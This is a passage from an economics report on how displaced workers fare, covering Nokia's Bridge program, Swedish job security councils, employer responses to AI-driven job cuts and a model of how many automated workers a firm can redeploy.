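Nokia counted almost 18,000 participants in its program worldwide, 5,000 of them in Finland. According to the company, 60 percent knew their next step by the time they left, and participants founded about 1,000 firms, more than 400 of them in Finland. *Structural Change in the ICT Sector*, by researchers at the Finnish institute ETLA, reports that more than three-quarters of the people who left Nokia between 2009 and 2014 found a new job, and that 9.6 percent were unemployed. These are only placement rates, so they can't show how many people would have found work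 without the program.

### How former Nokia workers fared

*The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) follows about 11,800 people who left Nokia in seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012, and compares them with matched workers who lost jobs at other Finnish firms at about the same time. The matched workers lived in the same county and were similar in age, sex, education, field and length of service.

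| Status of former Nokia workers after three years | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Working for another employer | 59% | 68% |
| Running their own business | 3% | 9% |
| Unemployed | 25% | 15% |
| Outside the workforce | 12% | 6% |

Former Nokia workers were 5 percentage points more likely than the matched workers to be unemployed after three years, and their incomes fell by about 10 percent more. Five years after the layoffs, the two groups had similar incomes, although the Nokia workers had started with higher incomes. They had lost the extra pay that came with working for a well-paying employer, much like the German workers Schmieder and colleagues studied.

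Nokia's workers might have done even worse without Bridge, so these losses don't show that it failed. To isolate its effect, the economists measured the gap between Nokia workers and matched workers in layoffs before 2011, when Bridge began, and checked whether the gap was smaller in later layoffs. Bridge did not measurably improve employment or income, for workers with or without a degree.

That test may slightly understate the program's effect. The later layoffs were larger, so more former colleagues were looking for work at once, and Bridge may have offset some of that extra competition. The test also can't show whether the severance helped, because both groups received it.

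The one visible effect was on new businesses. Nokia workers with degrees were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a firm than the matched workers before Bridge and 5.4 points more likely afterwards, though the increase of 1.9 points is imprecise. It implies about 60 extra firms, roughly one in seven of the firms Nokia counted in Finland, so most of the grants probably went to people who would have started a firm anyway. The grants in Finland cost 10.6 million euros, or about 177,000 euros for each extra firm. Over eight years the extra firms would have provided some 9,300 months of employment, at a cost of 1,136 euros a month. That could be good value, depending on how many of the people the firms hired would otherwise have been out of work.

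Barrios-Fernández and colleagues found that firms founded by former Nokia workers were less likely than other new firms to survive eight years, but that the survivors were similar in size. ETLA's *Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels* (2025) reports that revenue at firms founded by former Nokia workers grew 16 percent faster than at a control group. The results are compatible because the former Nokia workers' firms in the first study started with lower revenue and then caught up.

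Several things outside the program made these outcomes possible. Nokia was losing its main business but, unlike a bankrupt company, could still afford the severance and the grants. Finland's unemployment insurance replaced about 60 to 70 percent of previous pay for up to 500 days, and public employment offices offered their own start-up grants. The IT industry was still growing elsewhere. Even so, a quarter of the workers without degrees were unemployed three years later.

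### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish white-collar unions negotiated the first job security agreement with employers in the 1970s because they thought public employment offices served their members poorly. Similar agreements now cover about 60 percent of the labor force. Employers and unions jointly run job security councils, which help laid-off workers find new jobs. The largest for private employers are TRR, for white-collar staff, and TSL, for blue-collar workers. Workers made redundant by a member firm can start seeing a coach during their notice period.

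*Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson 2018) describes how TSL helps laid-off workers in Sweden find new jobs. TSL covers some 900,000 workers at almost 100,000 companies, and each company pays 0.3 percent of its wage bill. After a layoff, the firm and the union apply together on the workers' behalf and choose a coaching company from an approved list. If the firm is bankrupt, the union applies alone. The coach helps each worker decide what jobs to look for, write applications and prepare for interviews. From 2006 to 2012, the period studied, TSL paid about 22,000 kronor (2,500 dollars) per worker and rarely paid for training, though it has offered more training since 2017.

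An agreement may also top up a worker's unemployment benefits, depending on age, contract and length of service, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. TUAC stresses that the councils build on strong protection against dismissal and wide collective bargaining, which would make them hard to copy in a country without either.

Even in Sweden, this help did not reach everyone. To qualify for TSL's help, a worker needed a permanent job of at least 16 hours a week and a year's continuous service with member firms. About half of the blue-collar workers given notice in the years Andersson studied went through the program.

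### Whether the coaching works

Admirers of the councils usually quote the figure that over 85 percent of displaced Swedish workers find a new job within a year (Government Executive, 2017). It covers displaced workers in general, including those who would have found a job by themselves, so it can't show how much the councils contribute.

Andersson's study was the first to evaluate a council using a proper comparison group. Workers need twelve months' service to qualify for help from TSL, so she compared people with slightly more than a year to people with slightly less, who should otherwise be much alike. Crossing the threshold raised the share who took part by 35 percentage points, so she scaled up the differences in outcomes to estimate the effect of taking part. The sample was 2,449 people who had lost their jobs in layoffs of five or more.

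She found no clear effect on unemployment or income, but the estimates are imprecise. The program appeared to raise the chance of becoming unemployed by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, so the true effect could be a reduction of about 20 points or an even larger increase.

The next job did seem to last longer. Participants were 42 percentage points more likely to stay in it for at least 18 months. That is a surprisingly large effect, because the median participant met with a coach only three times, according to a TSL survey. When Andersson included people whose exact starting date was uncertain, the effect became smaller and was no longer statistically significant.

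The study covers only people who had recently changed jobs, so they already knew how to look for work. Their average age was 32. A 55-year-old machinist who last applied for a job at 20 might gain much more from a coach, but the study can't measure that.

More intensive help has had clearer results. Andersson cites a Danish experiment in which unemployed people met a caseworker every two weeks for 13 weeks and then spent more time in work. *Long‐term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden* found that shipyard workers and miners who received extra public support after losing their jobs had higher employment and earnings by 1999 than people who lost jobs in plant closures in 1987–88 and did not receive such support. The two groups came from different industries, so the comparison is looser than Andersson's, but it covers a much longer period.

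### Public money for coaching and study

In October 2022 the Swedish government began to help fund this system, as part of a reform that also changed employment law. The government compensates employers who pay into a registered council, and it set up a public body for workers without a collective agreement. People whose temporary contracts end can also qualify, but they make up only 3 to 7 percent of participants in any quarter, while temporary workers make up 14 percent of employees.

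Kammarkollegiet, the government agency in charge, published its first follow-up, *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, in February 2026. About 111,000 people had started receiving help after losing a job or coming to the end of a contract. Those laid off for lack of work typically started getting help 60 to 80 days before their last day, and about half of them never became unemployed. Some of that half had retired or gone on sick leave, and there is no comparison group, so this again does not show that the help worked.

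Since 2023, the more ambitious part of the reform has paid established workers to study, through a mix of grants and loans. By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied, according to *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025), a report by the student aid agency CSN. The agency paid 577 million kronor to 5,200 people in 2023 and 1.2 billion to 12,400 in 2024, or roughly 100,000 kronor per person in each year.

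Many applicants didn't meet the conditions, and at one point the money ran out. Decisions took so long that some people never started their course. A worker with two months' notice can't plan around an answer that comes after the term has started. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, blames complex rules and a short preparation time, and expected that from 2025 onward decisions would arrive before courses began.

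Only a third of those who received the study support in 2023 said that they would not, or probably would not, have studied without it. *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024), published by the research organization SNS, argues that the support should go mainly to people who can't otherwise afford to study, and should lead to courses they wouldn't have taken anyway. Nearly all recipients already had a job when they started studying, so the support suits a worker who expects software to replace her in a few years.

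### What a shared fund can pay for

Pooling works because few member firms collapse at once. If the average worker covered by TSL earns 300,000 kronor a year, her employer pays 900 kronor a year for her. When a firm with 50 workers closes, coaching them costs 1.1 million kronor, which is what the firm would contribute in 24 years. But the fund would collect 810 million kronor a year from all its members, enough to coach about 37,000 people, or 4 percent of the workers it covers. The same money would replace half the wages of only 1.2 percent of covered workers for six months.

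Sweden had a large test of pooling when the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025. In the first half of that year, 2,104 residents of Skellefteå, the northern town where it had its main factory, began receiving transition support. That was almost 5 percent of the town's working-age population. Northvolt could not have paid for this support itself, but thousands of other employers funded the councils. The public employment service used EU money to offer extra help, such as grants for people who had to move for a new job, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Riktade insatser för dig som blivit uppsagd från Northvolt* (2025). Workers at Northvolt's suppliers also qualified.

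A council, like a German transfer company, can't create vacancies, so pooling doesn't solve a fall in hiring across the economy. Demand for help can also rise quickly. Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022) reports that applications to TRR doubled between March and May 2020, when 32,000 more white-collar workers received notice than in the same months of 2019. If a tenth of TSL's workers lost their jobs in one year, coaching them would cost almost two and a half years of contributions in the example above.

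Sweden has had a milder version of this in recent years. Job advertisements fell by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, and by 31 percent from 2022 to 2025, according to the job site Jobbland (2026). Unemployment reached 8.8 percent in 2025 (Statistics Sweden, *Labour Force Surveys (LFS), 2025*, 2026). Of the people who started transition support in late 2022, 57 percent had left it for a job within about a year, compared with 53 percent of those who started in the third quarter of 2024. The share whom the councils could not follow up rose from 8 to 13 percent, which could account for the whole drop. The system therefore seems to have coped with a moderate decline in hiring. But employers were still publishing more than a million advertisements a year, and even then about a fifth of participants were still receiving support after twelve months.

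## What employers have done about AI so far

Sweden's job security councils record how many laid-off workers they help. The United States keeps no similar count, so the best-known figures on jobs lost to AI come from company announcements. These figures suggest AI accounts for a small share of American layoffs so far. Some large employers have promised to retrain staff whose work is disappearing, but they have published little about where those people ended up.

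### The count of AI job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI from January to July 2026, about 24 percent of the total (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn't buying*, 2026), compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. The latest count, for January to November, is 142,393, or 21 percent of all cuts (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Total announced cuts for those months fell 41 percent from a year earlier, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

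The monthly figures vary widely because a few large announcements can dominate a month's total. The May figures below come from CME Group (2026). The July figures come from *The Redeployment Gap*, a blog post by Vardi, an employee of Gloat, which sells software for moving staff between jobs.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
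| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| October | about 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

May and November together account for 42 percent of the year's job cuts that employers blamed on AI. The cuts were even more concentrated the year before. In October 2025 alone, employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts, more than half of that year's total, according to Fortune (2025).

These numbers depend on what employers choose to say. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may call the same decision a reorganization. The count also includes both immediate layoffs and plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, one of the few American firms with an employment guarantee in 1929, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation.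 Over four years that is 5 to 9 percent a year, and attrition might cover much of it.

The consumer products industry announced more job cuts than any other in November, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes an executive at the outplacement firm as saying that such companies, not only technology firms, are now citing AI. That matters to displaced clerks, who might otherwise have moved from one of these industries to another.

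The AI count is still small beside ordinary layoffs. It averages about 12,900 a month, which would be about 0.7 percent of the 1.9 million people American employers laid off or discharged in March 2026. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, report a similar result from a Gallup survey in the first quarter of 2026. Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to explain its main cause in their own words, and 1 percent named AI or automation. Many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and AI could have influenced some of those decisions. The survey also left out anyone who had already found another job. But employers may exaggerate AI's role and workers may not know about it, so the closeness of the two figures is somewhat reassuring.

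### Hiring in exposed occupations

AI seems to have affected hiring more than layoffs, which fits the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among the youngest workers in exposed occupations. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found that unemployment had not risen systematically in the most exposed occupations, but that young people were starting jobs in them about 14 percent less often than before ChatGPT. The 14 percent estimate was barely statistically significant.

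In 2025 the Harvard economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared American firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than because more people left. None of these studies can fully separate AI from other changes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom after the pandemic.

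The wider job market was also weakening. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though unemployment was only 4 percent (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). If hiring slows generally, a firm that protects its own staff by not replacing people who leave makes it harder for workers displaced elsewhere to find jobs.

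### AT&T's retraining drive

The best-known American retraining program began in 2013, long before generative AI. Today's AT&T, successor to the company that once replaced its telephone operators, started it while moving from copper lines and hardware switches to software. Managers estimated that about 100,000 of its roughly 240,000 employees worked in jobs that would probably disappear within a decade. AT&T promised to help staff qualify for other jobs in the company and planned to spend about $1 billion by 2020.

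AT&T employees could look up online which jobs were growing, what they paid and which skills they still lacked. They could then take short courses or study for an online master's degree, with help toward the tuition, but mostly in their own time. Randall Stephenson, then the chief executive, said in 2016 that people who didn't spend five to ten hours a week learning would make themselves obsolete.

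Spread over the whole workforce, $1 billion in seven years comes to about $600 per employee a year. Five hours of study a week comes to about 250 hours a year, worth $7,500 at $30 an hour. Workers who followed Stephenson's advice therefore contributed far more than the company did.

John Donovan, a senior AT&T executive, and Cathy Benko wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that 140,000 of the company's employees were preparing for new roles. Retrained staff filled half of AT&T's technology management openings in the first half of that year, but that share isn't enough to work out how many of the 140,000 moved. If there were 2,000 such openings, for example, 1,000 people would have moved, fewer than 1 percent of those in training.

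AT&T's workforce fell from about 243,000 at the end of 2013 to about 141,000 at the end of 2024, an average decline of about 5 percent a year. Its purchases of DirecTV and Time Warner explain little of the drop, because it bought both after 2013 and had given them up by 2022. Attrition could in theory have covered a decline that slow, but AT&T also closed call centers and laid off technicians, over the protests of its main union, the Communications Workers of America. Its published figures don't show how many of the 100,000 people in threatened jobs were still there when those jobs disappeared, or whether those who trained would have done well anyway.

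### IKEA's call-center staff

IKEA's program is a clearer case of redeployment, because the new work was already growing. In 2021 Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie to answer customers' questions. By 2023 Billie had handled about 47 percent of the queries sent to the call centers, and Ingka said it had trained 8,500 call-center workers since 2021 as interior design advisers, who sold advice and furniture by phone and video. Ingka sold 1.3 billion euros of goods through those channels in its 2022 financial year, a little over 3 percent of its total sales, and hoped to reach 10 percent by 2028.

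Ingka estimated that Billie had saved almost 13 million euros in about two years, or roughly 1,500 euros for each retrained worker. Dismissing the workers would have saved far more in wages, so Ingka was betting that they would bring in more by selling kitchens than they cost. That depended on customers wanting the advice. A company that runs a call center for an electricity supplier might have nothing similar to sell.

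Ingka's public figures don't show how many of the 8,500 moved fully into the new work, whether their pay changed, or how many were still with the company two years later. Its total workforce fell from about 177,000 in 2022 to about 165,000 in 2023, but it was closing its Russian stores at the time, and a company-wide total can't show what happened to this one group.

### Amazon's pledges and its cuts

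In 2019 Amazon promised to spend $700 million training 100,000 American employees by 2025. Two years later it raised the pledge to $1.2 billion and 300,000 people, which lowered the planned spending from $7,000 to $4,000 per person. The best-known part, Career Choice, pays tuition for hourly workers, most of them in warehouses. Many of the courses prepare them for jobs at other employers, such as hospitals, so the program can succeed even when graduates leave Amazon instead of moving to new jobs there.

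Amazon's recent cuts fell on a different group, its corporate workers. It announced about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, nearly 9 percent of a corporate workforce of around 350,000. Most of those affected had 90 days to look for another job inside the company and received severance if they didn't find one. Amazon has not published how many found one.

It is also unclear whether AI caused these layoffs. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. After the October announcement, he said that AI was not the main reason and that the company had built up too many layers of management. Amazon still had more than 1.5 million employees, mostly in its warehouses, so it could go ahead with both the pledge and the cuts. It could pay for warehouse workers to train as nurses while giving office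 workers whose jobs were cut, even those with ten years' service, 90 days to find a new post.

### The workers Accenture chose not to retrain

The consulting firm Accenture had trained around 550,000 of its staff in the basics of generative AI by September 2025. That month its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors the company was quickly dismissing people it did not expect to be able to retrain in the skills it needed. Its headcount fell from about 791,000 to 779,000 in three months, then rose to about 784,000 by the end of November. The restructuring, which also included selling two businesses, cost roughly $923 million over six months, mostly for severance.

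Accenture therefore had vacancies, which can make retraining cheaper than dismissal. It evidently thought retraining some staff would take too long or fail too often, and it may have been right. The testers at Armour's Oklahoma City plant had also expected training to help few displaced workers. But Armour's committee included union officials, while Accenture decided alone and hasn't published the test it used.

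Gallup's survey offers a little support for the idea that AI skills protect workers. James and Pendell report that technology workers who used AI in their jobs less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off from those jobs as workers who used it more often. This doesn't show that using AI would have saved anyone's job, because people on teams that managers already planned to close may have had less reason to start using it.

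Other profitable firms have paid people generously to leave. In July 2026 Visa cut about 2,600 jobs, roughly 7 percent of its staff, in a quarter when revenue rose by 14 percent. Vardi puts the severance cost at $563 million, or about $217,000 per job. That would replace almost a year and a half of pay for someone earning $150,000. It could cover much of what an average worker loses after a layoff in a good labor market, though not necessarily the losses of an older worker who never finds a comparable employer.

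### Programs that exist on paper

The outplacement firm LHH surveyed 3,000 human resources (HR) leaders and more than 8,000 employees in seven countries. According to its *87% of HR Leaders Have Conducted or Plan Layoffs in 2026* (2026), 77 percent of the HR leaders said their organization offered targeted redeployment, but only 19 percent of the employees said they had experienced or recognized such a program.

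LHH sells redeployment services, so it benefits if employers believe that their programs are failing. The gap is also weaker evidence of failure than it appears. The employees did not necessarily work for the same companies as the HR leaders, and if a program moves one worker in a hundred each year, most of the other ninety-nine would not notice it. It is also unclear what the 77 percent measures. Ni, who runs the Chinese business of LHH's parent company, describes it in *AI is speeding workforce turnover* as the share of HR leaders who believe that better redeployment would reduce layoffs, and adds that more than half of them say they lack the infrastructure for it.

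Another result from the same survey is probably more useful because it doesn't make the respondents look good. Only 30 percent of HR leaders said they tracked redeployments, and 25 percent said they measured how long a move took. If those figures cover the whole sample, at least six in ten organizations that claim to have a program don't track the people it moves.

SHRM's *2026 Talent Trends* (2026) reports that 41 percent of HR professionals train existing employees for hard-to-fill jobs, but the trainees may come from jobs that were never at risk. Ni praises the Chinese retailer JD.com for retraining and reassigning staff, including warehouse workers who learned to maintain robots, but gives no numbers.

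LHH's respondents also blamed managers who hold on to good staff. Vardi explains that a manager who releases a strong worker bears the loss, while another team gets the benefit. She suggests that managers should have no veto over internal moves during a restructuring. The large Japanese firms described earlier mostly avoided this problem because central personnel departments decided who moved, though this also gave workers less say.

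### Employers that hired again

Some employers have found they still needed the people they cut. The research firm Forrester reports that 55 percent of employers regret layoffs they made because of AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Forrester also expects companies to quietly reverse half of such layoffs, often by hiring abroad or at much lower pay. That is a forecast, and employers who say they regret layoffs may not rehire.

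There are few named cases. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system that it said had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. Within weeks the bank admitted it had misjudged its needs, apologized, and let the workers keep their jobs, move to other jobs in the bank, or leave with a payment. The workers had a union that could challenge the bank's figures, and the bank reversed the cuts before most of them would have had to look for work elsewhere.

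The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost cutting had gone too far and hurt quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it had stopped replacing people who left. But most of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors and, like the subcontractors' employees in Japanese shipyards, had no claim on a job at Klarna.

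A mistaken layoff harms the worker even if the employer later restores the job, because the employer may offer it to someone else. These cases strengthen the argument for waiting a few months before dismissing anyone, since the employer learns in that time whether the software does the work.

### RAISE US

The largest new effort to improve on this record is RAISE US, a nonprofit that Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as its main partners, so some of the money comes from companies that sell AI. By late October, commitments had passed $735 million after Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family joined (Allen, 2026,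 *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate*). The target is $1 billion.

RAISE US is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Raimondo expects little bold action from Congress in the next few years and hopes it will later copy what works in the states (Boak, 2026, *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*). In Arkansas, the group supports an AI tool that directs job seekers to training and employers. In Maryland, it plans to create a fund for new ways of helping people change careers, and to help displaced workers who want to start a business.

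It also plans to work with large employers to test ways of retraining workers and moving them within the company. It wants to test short-time work and wage insurance with academic researchers. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker's next job pays less, which would address the longest-lasting loss in the German records.

RAISE US has enough money for trials but not for supporting everyone. PYMNTS reports that it plans to spend its first $500 million over three to four years, or roughly $125 to $167 million a year. Divided among the roughly 155,000 workers a year whose job cuts employers attributed to AI, at the 2026 rate, that would come to between $800 and $1,100 each. The Swedish council TSL was spending about $2,500 per worker on coaching alone.

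In its first four months, RAISE US announced money, partners and plans but no results for workers, which would be too early to expect. It says it will measure success by whether people find good jobs and keep them, which is a better standard than how many start a course. It takes no corporate money for its policy research, which should make it easier to publish a disappointing result about an employer that funds its other work.

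### What an evaluation would need

None of the employers described here has published a full account of what happened to one group of displaced workers. Such an account would show how many people's jobs disappeared, including those of temporary staff and contractors, how many of these people were offered another job, how many accepted, and what they earned one and three years later. AT&T and IKEA have mostly reported how many people were in training, while Amazon has reported pledges. Without a full account, an employer could use the most capable tenth of its displaced staff to fill a few vacancies and truthfully describe the program as a success.

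Even a full account would need a comparison group. A company with more applicants than training places could choose trainees by lottery and follow both those selected and those turned away. If it introduces the software in some offices first, researchers could compare similar workers across offices, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared telephone operators across cities. Contractors and people who leave are harder to follow, since the company's records usually stop on their last day.

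The trial would also need enough people. Suppose that a share $p$ of displaced workers would have a job after a year without help, and that the program raises this share by $d$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

workers. If 60 percent would find work anyway and the program adds 5 percentage points, the size of the gain from German transfer companies, then $n$ is about 1,500, or 3,000 people in all. Amazon's cuts were large enough for such a trial. An insurer that displaces 300 clerks would have to pool its results with nine similar employers. RAISE US could arrange that, since one of its supporters is ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than a million employers and could follow many of the workers from one job to the next.

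## Whether employer support can scale when many industries automate at once

An employer can estimate, without waiting for trial results, how many displaced workers it could place. The number depends on how many jobs disappear, how quickly, and how many other employees leave voluntarily. When many firms automate at once, fewer people leave, so each firm has fewer vacancies just when it needs more.

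### How many people a firm can place

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 employees and isn't growing. Software can do 2,000 of its jobs, mostly in claims and customer records. Every year 10 percent of the staff quit or retire. The insurer can train displaced clerks to fill half of the openings in the remaining 8,000 jobs. The other half require an actuary, a lawyer or somebody else with years of training.

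If the insurer automates over five years, 59 percent of its original staff will still be there at the end (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Of the 2,000 people in the automated jobs, 819 will have left and 1,181 will need another job there. Of the other 8,000, 3,276 will have left, which gives displaced clerks 1,638 openings, so the insurer can keep everybody who wants to stay. The openings also come soon enough. If the insurer cuts 400 jobs each year, it never has to place more than 360 people in a year, and about 400 suitable jobs open up annually.

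If the firm automates in one year, 1,800 clerks will need other jobs there, but only 400 suitable openings will exist. That leaves 1,400 clerks, or 70 percent of those whose jobs disappeared, without a suitable job at the firm.

To see what happens with other numbers, let $a$ be the share of jobs that software removes, $r$ the share of the original staff who remain when it has done so, and $f$ the share of vacancies that displaced workers can fill. Everybody has a place as long as

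$$a\,r \le f(1-a)(1-r).$$

The left side counts the people to place and the right side the openings for them, both as shares of the original workforce. Solving for $a$ gives the largest share of jobs a firm can automate without running out of places:

$$a_{\max} = \frac{f(1-r)}{r + f(1-r)}.$$

With $f$ at one half, the limits are as follows.

| Time taken to automate | 10% of staff leave each year | 4% of staff leave each year |
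|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% of jobs | 2% of jobs |
| Two years | 10% | 4% |
| Five years | 26% | 10% |
| Ten years | 48% | 20% |

The assumption that clerks can fill half the vacancies may be too optimistic. Over five years, the insurer could cope only if they filled at least 36 percent. Accenture and the testers at Armour both doubted that retraining would work for many people.

The right-hand column describes a common shock, in which many industries automate at once. People rarely resign when they can't find another job, so departures fall toward the number of retirements. If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, 2.5 percent of a workforce retires each year, so a 4 percent departure rate would cover retirements and a few other departures. At that rate, the insurer that automates over five years would have about 1,631 clerks to place and 739 openings, leaving about 892 people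 without a place. Placing all the clerks would take almost ten years.

Employers would be partly responsible for the lower departure rate. Many people who leave a firm go to another one, which they can do only if that firm hires from outside. A firm that moves its own staff into every job they can do closes those jobs to outsiders. One insurer can do this without affecting its own departure rate, but if every insurer and bank does it, fewer people will quit anywhere, and each firm will have fewer vacancies for its own clerks.

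Redeployment therefore protects current staff partly at the expense of people looking for work. Without automation, the insurer would hire 4,095 people over the five years to replace the original employees who left. With automation, it hires only 2,095, because it ends up with 8,000 employees however it treats its clerks. In the one-year case, if it kept the 1,400 waiting clerks, it would go almost four years without hiring outsiders for any job those clerks could do. Those outsiders would include clerks whose employers had gone bankrupt or dismissed them.

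### What happened at firms that automated

Studies of earlier automation in Germany and the Netherlands suggest that most existing staff stayed, as they could in the five-year example. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German regions by their exposure to industrial robots, which it predicted from each region's mix of industries. For example, if a third of a region's workers make cars, and car makers install 60 robots for every 1,000 of their workers, the car industry adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure.

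In the more exposed regions, manufacturing lost jobs, but new service jobs fully offset the loss. People who already worked in the plants had more stable employment than before because they took over new tasks. Most of the loss fell on young people entering the labor force. The burden at the insurer would be divided in much the same way, with most of it falling on the people it no longer hires rather than on its current clerks.

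Germany adjusted to robots under easier conditions than AI would create by automating many industries at once. Robots spread gradually and mostly in manufacturing, while service industries were growing and took on young Germans who didn't get factory work. AI software for office work would remove jobs in those service industries.

Dutch workers fared somewhat worse. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually direct measure, the amount that Dutch firms in all private non-financial industries reported spending on automation from 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to spend on automation in occasional large bursts, so the economists could treat each burst as an event and compare workers before and after it with workers at other firms.

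After such a burst, existing staff became more likely to leave. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* finds that they lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings over five years, mainly because they worked fewer days. For someone earning 48,000 a year that is about 4,300, compared with the 67,000 that an American man with the same pay would lose after a mass layoff in a good labor market. But the 9 percent is an average over everyone at the firm, including people the new equipment never affected. If the whole loss had fallen on workers who each lost 1.4 years of pay, as in the mass layoff example, they would make up about 6 in 100 employees. In the insurer's one-year case, 14 in 100 would lose their place.

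Older workers, those with a middle level of education, and staff of smaller firms lost more. Firm size probably matters because a small firm has few vacancies. A company with 50 employees and the same proportions as the insurer would have ten displaced people and about two suitable openings a year, perhaps for a driver and a night receptionist. An earlier draft of the Dutch study, *Automatic Reaction*, found that benefits offset only part of the loss, and that automation displaced people more gradually and in far smaller numbers than mass layoffs did.

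*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen et al., 2020) reports that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than other firms in both revenue and employment, although their hiring slowed sharply around the time of the investment. Growth gives a firm extra vacancies, which the insurer in the example doesn't have. Some of their growth may have come from taking customers from competitors that didn't automate. Job losses at those competitors wouldn't be counted among the losses at automating firms, so the firm-level figures could understate the harm across an industry.

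The Dutch researchers found no such losses when firms invested in computers. AI products could resemble either computers or automation. An assistant that helps a claims handler write letters works much like a computer, while an agent that settles the claim without her is closer to the automation that caused Dutch workers to lose days of work.

Neither study covers a period when nearly every employer automated within the same few years. A Dutch warehouse worker who left an automating firm could apply to firms that weren't automating that year. AT&T's automation is the closest test. The generation after the displaced operators found other work in most cities, but not in those with the deepest slumps.

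### How fast the jobs might go

Forecasters disagree about how much time firms will have. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects very little. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. It put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

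Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI was helping with the research. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large boost from AI by November was less than 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model.

If they are right, software that can do the insurer's clerical work will exist within a year or two. In that time, normal departures would open places for 5 to 10 percent of its staff, not 20. Even that is probably too high, because the same software could do many of the jobs the clerks might move to. If the clerks could fill only a tenth of the vacancies, the limit on automation in one year would fall from 5 percent of jobs to about 1 percent.

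*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, whether and when an AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert thought this had an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

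If people kept leaving at the normal rate, a firm that had until 2039 could automate 59 percent of its jobs and still place everyone. But the insurer could automate its claims desk before AI beats the best actuaries and lawyers. Someone could expect the milestone in 2050 and, without contradiction, expect a fifth of an insurer's jobs to disappear before 2032, so the institute's dates are less reassuring for clerks than they look.

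Recent forecasting records are also evidence against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. In the institute's own survey, for example, the experts' median forecast was that the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

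The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and forecast progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. At that pace, the step they had expected to take one year would take about 16 months, which makes little difference to an insurer that needs five years.

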